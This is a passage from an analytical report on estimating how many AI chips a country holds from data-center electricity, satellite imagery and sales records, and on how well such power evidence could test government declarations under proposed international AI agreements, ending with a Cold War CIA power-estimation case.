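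The calculation also assumes that the cooling model has no bias shared across sites. If the model overestimated power at every site in a hot country, that error would not average out either. In the extreme case, where the power errors were also identical at every site, the national range would be as wide as the range for one site.

### Scaling up for missing sites

The total so far covers only known sites. An analyst can account for the others by dividing it by coverage, the share of the country's AI compute at known sites. Epoch AI estimated its coverage of the world at 46% on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Dividing by 46% multiplies the known total by 2.2, while dividing by 30% or 79% multiplies it by 3.3 or 1.3. The highest result is 2.6 times the lowest, even if the analyst knows the compute at every known site exactly.

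Coverage has improved a lot. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their database of AI supercomputers held 10 to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database covered 44% by September 2026, with 86 sites. The 13 sites added since then raised coverage by only two percentage points, probably because companies were also installing chips at sites outside the database.

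Worldwide coverage is a poor guide to coverage of any one country. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese. It attributes the low number to what open sources can verify, and warns that the number doesn't show where companies are building.

Applying the world figure of 46% to China could give a badly wrong estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production to get about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country. An analyst who knew only of Huawei's Horinger site, which has 81,000, and divided by 46% would get 176,000, about a tenth of that total. Including the two other Chinese sites would raise the result, but there is no reason to expect a ratio calculated mostly from American sites to give the right answer for China.

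Coverage also tends to be higher for larger systems. Pilz and colleagues covered about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs they examined, but only about 10% of the performance of all AI chips produced. Coverage would probably be much higher for a country with most of its chips at a few large sites than for one that spreads them over hundreds of server rooms.

### Circular evidence

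Scaling up has a more basic problem. Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing the compute at its known sites with the total from its estimates of chip sales:

coverage = compute at known sites / compute sold

If an analyst then divides the compute at known sites by coverage, the known sites cancel out and the result is the compute sold. Epoch AI's figure is for deployed chips, so it presumably also allows for chips not yet running. Apart from that allowance, the scaled-up world total is just the sales estimate, and the satellite images and permits have no effect on it.

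Sales records also affect other steps:

- The ownership figures that Epoch AI uses to infer a site's chip model start from its estimates of total sales.
- The compute estimate for Horinger rests partly on which chips were available, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A shortage of Ascend chips in the sales data would therefore affect the estimate for the building.
- The American electricity total comes from shipment estimates, as explained earlier.

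Some of Epoch AI's figures for xAI's and Amazon's chips come from the companies' data centers, so an analyst has to set those figures aside before comparing the chip and data-center databases.

Even so, Epoch AI's sales estimates came close to Nvidia's own figures. Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million from revenue and prices. The Hopper figure was too high and the Blackwell figure about 15% too low, so the total was only 2% below Nvidia's. For most individual estimates in the sales data, Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of about a factor of 1.5 either way, which is still narrower than the power-based range for a hundred sites.

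Shipment forecasts are less reliable. Smith and colleagues compared several releases of market research data and found that the forecast for accelerator shipments in 2030 fell by as much as half in newer releases. The forecasts also convert future high-end chips into B300 equivalents, based on silicon area. This suits an electricity forecast, because power rises with silicon area, but it doesn't show how many chips companies will ship.

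Sales records show who bought the chips better than where the chips are, which limits their use for a national count. For example, ChinaTalk's 90% range for chips smuggled into China is 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100-equivalents, a sevenfold difference. An estimate based only on buildings and meters doesn't depend on how the chips arrived, because a smuggled chip uses as much power as a legal one.

### What remains without sales records

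An analyst who excludes sales records can still use the power of known sites, their opening dates, chip counts disclosed by operators, and the national total for data-center electricity if the country measures it. Known sites give a minimum chip count and the total for all data centers gives a maximum, but there is no good way to choose a best estimate between them from this evidence.

Imagine a country whose data centers draw an average of 1,000 MW from the grid, of which known AI sites use 300 MW. At an annual PUE of 1.1, the known sites have an average IT load of 273 MW. If they use only B200s, which average at most 80% of their rated power, they have at least 163,000 chips. If every data center in the country served AI and the chips averaged 60% of their rated power, there could be up to 726,000. The ceiling is about 4.5 times the floor, and neither requires an assumption about coverage.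 Any on-site generation that the meters missed would have to be added.

The range is much wider if the chip model is unknown. The known sites could have as few as 109,000 Rubin chips, while all the data centers could run as many as 1.8 million A100s, almost 17 times the low estimate. Most of the precision in published estimates therefore depends on knowing which chips companies have bought.

Some evidence about chip models doesn't depend on sales volumes. A site with a steady load since 2023 can't have started with B200s, which Nvidia first shipped in late 2024. Very dense cooling makes a hall full of A100s unlikely. At sites such as Abilene, the developer has disclosed the chip count, so the analyst doesn't need to infer it. These clues could remove the extremes of the range, but they are available only for some sites.

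A country's compute can also be estimated from how much its AI industry needs. ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino did this for China, based on what it takes to train and run the country's AI models, and reached almost the same result as the supply-side article, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents including chips that Chinese users rent abroad. The two writers worked separately and compared notes only afterward. Their agreement is encouraging, but partly luck, because both methods have large uncertainties. ChinaTalk notes that companies disclose little about business use, the largest inference category in the demand estimate, and that any such estimate can leave out whole categories of use.

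### Worst cases and probable ranges

An analyst can also combine uncertainties by setting every factor to its most extreme value. For the single site above, multiplying the four 80% factors gives 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 2.73, for a range of 9,300 to 70,000 chips. Adding the variances instead gives a range of 15,000 to 43,000.

If the four factors are independent, stacking their worst cases in this way gives a range that would contain the true count about 99% of the time, rather than 80%. Each factor has a 10% chance of being above its upper end, so the chance that all four are is one in 10,000. The stacked range could be useful for a ceiling, where the analyst wants to be nearly certain, but it would make a best estimate look less informative than it is.

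Smith and colleagues' forecast for American data centers in 2030 shows the difference. Their reference case is 649 TWh, and they varied a few assumptions separately:

| Change | Effect on electricity use in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 15% fewer AI accelerators | −10.8% |
| Accelerators last four years instead of five | −9.1% |
| 15% more custom accelerators, such as TPUs | +2.4% |
| Higher idle power and utilization for inference | +20.6% |
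| All low values together | −19.6% |
| All high values together | +29.9% |

The last two rows give the published range of 521 to 843 TWh. They also include small changes to training utilization and, in the high case, a longer accelerator lifetime. Smith and colleagues call this a "stress test" and consider it unlikely that all the factors would reach their extremes at once.

Treating the changes as independent errors of comparable likelihood and combining their variances gives a range of about 560 to 790 TWh, which is almost 30% narrower. This range has no exact probability because Smith and colleagues did not say how likely each scenario was. The upper end falls only modestly because the inference assumptions account for most of it.

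Even the wider range, with its minimum of 521 TWh, excludes the International Energy Agency's projection of about 430 TWh for 2030, which used a broadly similar method but older shipment forecasts. Combining extreme values covers the case where a model's inputs all fall at the ends of their assumed ranges, but not the case where an input is wrong in every scenario.

ChinaTalk's 90% range for China, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, also appears to come from adding the ends of its component ranges. The low ends for legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access add up to 1.75 million, and the high ends add up to 4.8 million. If the four errors were independent, a 90% range would be closer to 2.2 to 4.0 million.

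That narrower range would probably understate the uncertainty. Smuggling and remote access both depend on how strictly governments enforce export controls, so errors in the two estimates may be related. ChinaTalk is also more cautious in its text, expressing confidence only in the order of magnitude. It raised its median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of a single alleged smuggling scheme.

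### Which record would help most

The hundred-site example can include missing sites if the analyst has a coverage estimate for that country. The next table assumes this estimate is as uncertain as Epoch AI's world figure but comes from separate evidence, so its errors are independent of the other errors. The 90% range for the national total is then a factor of 2.0 either way.

| Source of error | Share of variance, one site | Share of variance, national total | National range if this were known exactly |
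|---|---|---|---|
| Missing sites | Not applicable | 48% | 1.65 |
| AI share | 26% | 23% | 1.84 |
| IT power per chip | 19% | 17% | 1.89 |
| Rack occupancy | 13% | 11% | 1.93 |
| IT power of each site | 43% | Under 1% | 2.01 |

Uncertainty about site power is the largest source of error when estimating the chip count at one site, but the smallest when estimating the total across a hundred sites. It would still be important in a country with only two or three large sites.

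The order of the other sources of uncertainty depends on the assumed ranges. The AI share is much less certain if the analyst applies it to all of a country's data centers instead of a list of known AI data centers. If its 80% range were then a factor of 1.5, it would add more uncertainty than the missing sites, and the national range would widen to a factor of 2.2 either way. Unknown chip models could have a similar effect in a country that uses many generations of chips.

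Missing sites widen the range most in this example, so the most valuable record would be a complete list of data centers with their electricity use. A national electricity total alone would remove the need for a coverage estimate, but it would help less because the analyst would have to apply an AI share to every data center in the country. If that share had a range of 1.5, and uncertainty about how heavily the chips are used replaced uncertainty about occupancy, the national range would be about 1.9, hardly narrower than 2.0.

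Requiring operators to report the power of their AI servers separately would improve the estimate much more. It would deal with both missing sites and AI share, and narrow the range to about 1.45. If operators also reported their chip models, the range would narrow to about 1.27, and most of the remaining error would come from how heavily they use the chips. The survey proposed in the United States could collect the electricity figures, but outsiders would see only totals, so its usefulness for estimating chips would depend on whether those totals separate AI servers from ordinary ones.

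## Checking a declared chip stock against power evidence

A government's baseline declaration is its first statement of the AI chips on its territory. An analyst can test it by checking whether the country has enough power to run the declared chips and whether the declaration covers every powered AI site the analyst finds.

One million B200s in GB200 racks would need about 2.5 to 2.9 GW of facility power at full load, depending on peak PUE. A country whose data centers could draw only 1 GW couldn't run them all at full load, but it could still own them, because they would draw only about 420 MW of IT power when idle and none in storage. A shortage of power therefore suggests that the declaration includes chips that are idle, stored or on order. Power evidence is much less useful for detecting chips that a government leaves out of its declaration, which is usually the more worrying error.

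### A declaration of one million chips

Suppose a government declares 1 million chips and an analyst's 90% range from power evidence is 0.8 to 2.2 million, which is about as precise as the earlier estimate for a hundred known sites. The declaration falls within the range, so the evidence doesn't contradict it, but a declaration of 2 million would also have fallen within the range. If the true number is 2.2 million, the government has left out 1.2 million chips, more than it declared.

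The geometric midpoint of the range is 1.33 million chips, a third above the declared 1 million. This is weak evidence of an omission, because with errors this large, an estimate of 1.33 million is only about 1.5 times as likely if the country has 1.33 million chips as if it has 1 million. It is also weak evidence for the declaration. An analyst who began with even odds between 1 million and 2 million chips would end up only about 60% confident in the lower number.

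To work out how large an omission must be before the evidence exposes it, suppose the analyst rejects any declaration below the 90% range. An honest declaration would then fail 5% of the time. If the range extends by a factor of *f* either way, two formulas give the size of the true stock at which the test starts to work:

true stock exposed half the time = declared stock × *f*

true stock exposed 95% of the time = declared stock × *f*²

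In this example, *f* is 1.66.

| True stock | Undeclared chips | Chance that the test exposes the omission |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 million | 330,000 | 24% |
| 1.66 million | 660,000 | 50% |
| 2.0 million | 1.0 million | 73% |
| 2.75 million | 1.75 million | 95% |

The analyst could be nearly sure of noticing an omission only if the government left out almost two-thirds of its chips. With a stricter test, the analyst would catch smaller omissions but wrongly accuse more honest governments. If the analyst rejected every declaration below the best estimate, half of all honest declarations would fail.

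Sales records could help at the upper end. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and they expect further work to leave about a million untraced. If a country omitted 1.2 million chips from its declaration, many of them would therefore probably have known owners, and the analyst could ask those owners where the chips are.

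### Why a list of sites is easier to test

A 100 MW data center can run about 40,000 B200s, or 4% of the declared one million chips. The analyst couldn't detect its omission from a national total. If the government had to list its sites, however, an analyst who saw dense cooling equipment and turning fans at an unlisted address in a satellite image would immediately have reason to ask whether it was an undeclared data center.

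The 1.2 million chips that might be missing would fill about 30 sites of this size. If an outsider had a 10% chance of finding each site, the chance of finding none of them would be about 4%. This assumes that the chances are independent, which they would not be if the sites shared a design that is hard to recognize, such as Amazon's buildings without visible fans.

At 10 MW per site, near the limit of reliable satellite detection, the same chips would need 300 sites. If the outsider had only a 1% chance of finding each site, it would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But that site would hold only 4,000 chips, so finding it would show that the list was incomplete, but not by how much.

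An unlisted site could also be a bitcoin mine, an ordinary data center or an AI hall that is still waiting for its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests responding to ambiguous findings like this in steps. The other side could first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, and only later demand a pause in the use of some chips or impose penalties. If the investigation finds undeclared AI chips, the declaration is incomplete, even if its total matches the country's power use.

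A match in total power is much weaker evidence that a declaration is complete. The match could result from two errors that cancel out, such as an omitted site and an estimate of the AI share that is too low. Failing to find an unlisted site is reassuring only for the site sizes and regions the analyst has searched well.

Baker and colleagues distinguish between a correct declaration, which states only true things, and a complete one, which omits nothing. They also separate undeclared chips inside known data centers from those at unknown sites. A list of sites helps find the unknown ones, but a government could still understate the chip count at a listed site. An analyst estimating that count from outside the site has a 90% range of about a factor of 1.9 either way, so a declaration of only 60% of the chips could easily fall within it.

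*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes "power accounting", in which inspectors calculate how much power a site's declared chips should draw and compare that with the site's actual draw. Suppose a site declares 20,000 B200s, which need about 42 MW of IT power at full load, but its IT load peaks at 60 MW. The other 18 MW could be powering ordinary servers, about 8,700 undeclared B200s, or about 22,000 undeclared A100s. Scher and Thiergart warn that the method is difficult to use at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI and non-AI chips.

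### What the agreement proposals ask of power and imagery

In an early overview, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues list energy monitoring and remote sensing among the "national technical means", methods that a country can use without the permission of the country it is monitoring. They suggest estimating a site's computation from its energy use, but warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. They cite economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to check whether officials had exaggerated the growth.

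Koopmanschap and Barten disagree that a country can monitor another's power use on its own, because consumption records require the cooperation of utilities. Both positions are partly right. A country can photograph another's substations and transmission lines without permission, but these show only capacity. Learning how much electricity a site has used usually requires help from the utility or the operator.

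*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty that would require countries to move any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Countries would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest within two years. Inspectors would visit sites with unusually high power use, including aluminum smelters and desalination plants.

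The draft rates power monitoring as very useful for international verification of clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and gives it no role below 1,000. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and draw about 20 kW, so power evidence would not help with most of the range of cluster sizes the treaty covers. For smaller clusters, the draft relies mainly on mandatory reporting, sales records and inspections. This limitation matters less if most chips are in large clusters, as the draft assumes.

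Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, five of which include power monitoring and six satellite surveillance. They divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding existing undeclared chips. They conclude that the third task fails first as the size limit falls, because small sites are hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings. The other two tasks concern chips that inspectors already know about or can track from a small number of factories.

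If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for undeclared chips only when the agreement began. Power evidence would therefore be most useful for checking the baseline declaration of existing chips.

### Where the proposals disagree

Estimates differ on how large an undeclared site must be for searches to work. Scher and Thiergart think searches may be effective for data centers with more than 50,000 AI chips, while Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This is partly because Scher and Thiergart assume a determined government, while the lower limit is for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if they are deliberately concealed.

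The ratings for smaller sites also conflict. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the draft agreement rates satellites as somewhat useful and power monitoring as not useful. Koopmanschap and Barten rate them the other way around. Neither set of ratings is based on field tests. At that size, both methods would probably produce too many false leads to be useful for searching a whole country.

A deeper disagreement is over whether outside evidence should be central to verification. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, public information and inspections for undeclared clusters as supplements, because a government could get around them. Their six main methods are security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters inside data centers, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They also prefer to account for chips rather than electricity,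 because electricity has many other uses.

The disagreement is smaller in practice, because the draft agreement also doesn't rely on power records to prove that a declaration is complete. Under the agreement, these records are used to decide where to send inspectors, and a method can be useful for that even if it misses many sites. Baker and colleagues include power meters among their main methods, but for checking how declared chips are used, which requires access to the data center.

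Another reason Scher and Thiergart give for tracking chips instead of sites is that inspecting every medium-sized data center would take inspectors to many with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. But they also propose a registry that could cover every data center using more than 1 MW, even those without AI chips. An analyst could compare this registry with satellite images and utility records, so it would help with power evidence too.

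### What cooperation adds

Utility meter readings are useful because they don't come from the operator. If a government leaves a site out of its declaration, it will probably also leave that site out of its reports on PUE and rack occupancy. The utility would still have meter readings for a large customer at that address, unless the site generated all its own power.

The next table applies the earlier formulas to a declaration of 1 million chips. Its ranges come from the earlier example of a national estimate that allows for undiscovered sites.

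| Evidence available | 90% range, factor either way | Undeclared chips exposed half the time | Undeclared chips exposed 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence only | 2.0 | 1.0 million | 3.0 million |
| Electricity used by AI servers, reported separately | 1.45 | 450,000 | 1.1 million |
| The same, with chip models | 1.27 | 270,000 | 610,000 |

Even under the assumptions in the last row, the check could miss several large data centers. The improvements also depend on reports that cover every site, so someone would have to check the reports against utility records.

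At a listed site, an agreed method of measuring PUE would stop the two sides from arguing over how much of the power goes to cooling. A separate meter for the IT equipment would be better, because it would make PUE unnecessary. Occupancy reports would replace guesses such as the district average that Epoch AI applied to Huawei's buildings in Horinger.

Baker and colleagues describe a related practice in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checks the design of a nuclear facility, partly through visits during construction, to make sure that the building matches the country's declaration. For a data center, drawings of the electrical and cooling systems would also improve estimates of its capacity, and would have prevented Epoch AI's mistake about the fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site.

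Site visits are the most reliable check because inspectors can count the chips. The 20,000 B200s in the earlier example would fill about 280 racks, few enough to count in a day. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving each chip a unique identifier that inspectors can match to the declared inventory. Scher and Thiergart propose checking a random sample.

Inspectors don't have to visit every site. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 inspections a year. If a country listed 100 sites and had understated the chips at 10 of them, 18 random visits would have an 88% chance of including at least one of the 10. Inspectors could raise that chance by using power evidence to pick sites whose electricity use doesn't fit their declared chips. The IAEA already uses satellite images in a similar way, to assess what countries report and to plan inspections.

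Governments may resist publishing a list of sites because it could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They consider information about who owns chips less sensitive than information about how companies use them, because details of use could reveal valuable models and code. The draft agreement similarly describes electricity data as easier to share than most intelligence.

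### The Soviet enrichment plant

In the 1950s, American analysts used estimates of power supply to study the secret Soviet atomic industry. *The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967), a CIA article that was secret at the time, describes how Lowenhaupt's colleague Charles Reeves estimated the power supply to atomic plants in the Urals. One of them, at Verkh Neyvinsk, enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which uses a great deal of electricity. The output of such a plant is directly proportional to the power it consumes.

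In 1958, Reeves found a photograph of the region's electricity control room in a Soviet magazine. A board on the wall showed the power stations, transmission lines and substations, but censors had covered the names and meters. Reeves had once controlled the flow of power around Boston from a similar room. He recognized one hydroelectric station because he had seen the arrangement of its transmission lines in a Soviet trade journal, and he worked outward from that station.

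He took about five months to identify the rest and work out what it implied. Lowenhaupt reports that he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Pictures from high-altitude balloons showed the routes of some power lines through the forest.

In April 1959, Reeves estimated the supply to the enrichment plant at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July, and the images showed his estimate was only about 10% too high. CIA managers had doubted that his method would ever be reliable, or that a parallel effort by the agency's economists would be. The economists estimated how much electricity the region generated and subtracted ordinary consumption.

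Reeves's work is comparable to estimating AI chip counts because he combined many incomplete public records, which the U-2 photographs then checked independently. The economists' subtraction resembles trying to find AI's share of a national electricity total. Unfamiliar equipment also caused trouble in both cases. According to *Mission to Birch Woods*, another CIA article, interpreting photographs of Soviet atomic plants took months because Soviet engineers had designed their own plants instead of copying American ones.

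The comparison doesn't hold for finding sites, because Reeves was studying a few large plants whose locations the CIA already knew or suspected. *Cold War Atomic Intel* lists only ten closed nuclear cities in the Soviet Union, while a country can have hundreds of data centers. Power use also didn't always show what a site was for. Reeves estimated that an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 MW, but the CIA didn't learn that it made and stored nuclear weapons until it had the U-2 photographs.

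Inferring output from power is also harder for chips than for enriched uranium. An enrichment plant uses nearly all its power for one process and can't be packed into a warehouse. A data center can mix AI with ordinary computing, leave racks empty or replace its chips with models that each draw three times as much power, so even an exact power figure would leave the chip count uncertain. The U-2 photographs confirmed Reeves's estimate of the enrichment plant's power but did not show how much uranium it enriched.
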